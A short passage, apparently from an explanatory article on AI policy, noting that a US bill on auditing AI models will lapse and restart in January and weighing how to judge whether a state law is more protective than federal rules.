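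The bill will have to start again in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. Trahan has not released the full text. Someone will also have to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose federal law requires a licensed auditor to examine a model every year, and a state requires this only every two years but lets people sue if the model harms them. The researcher would probably call the state law weaker, and the lawyer might call it stronger.
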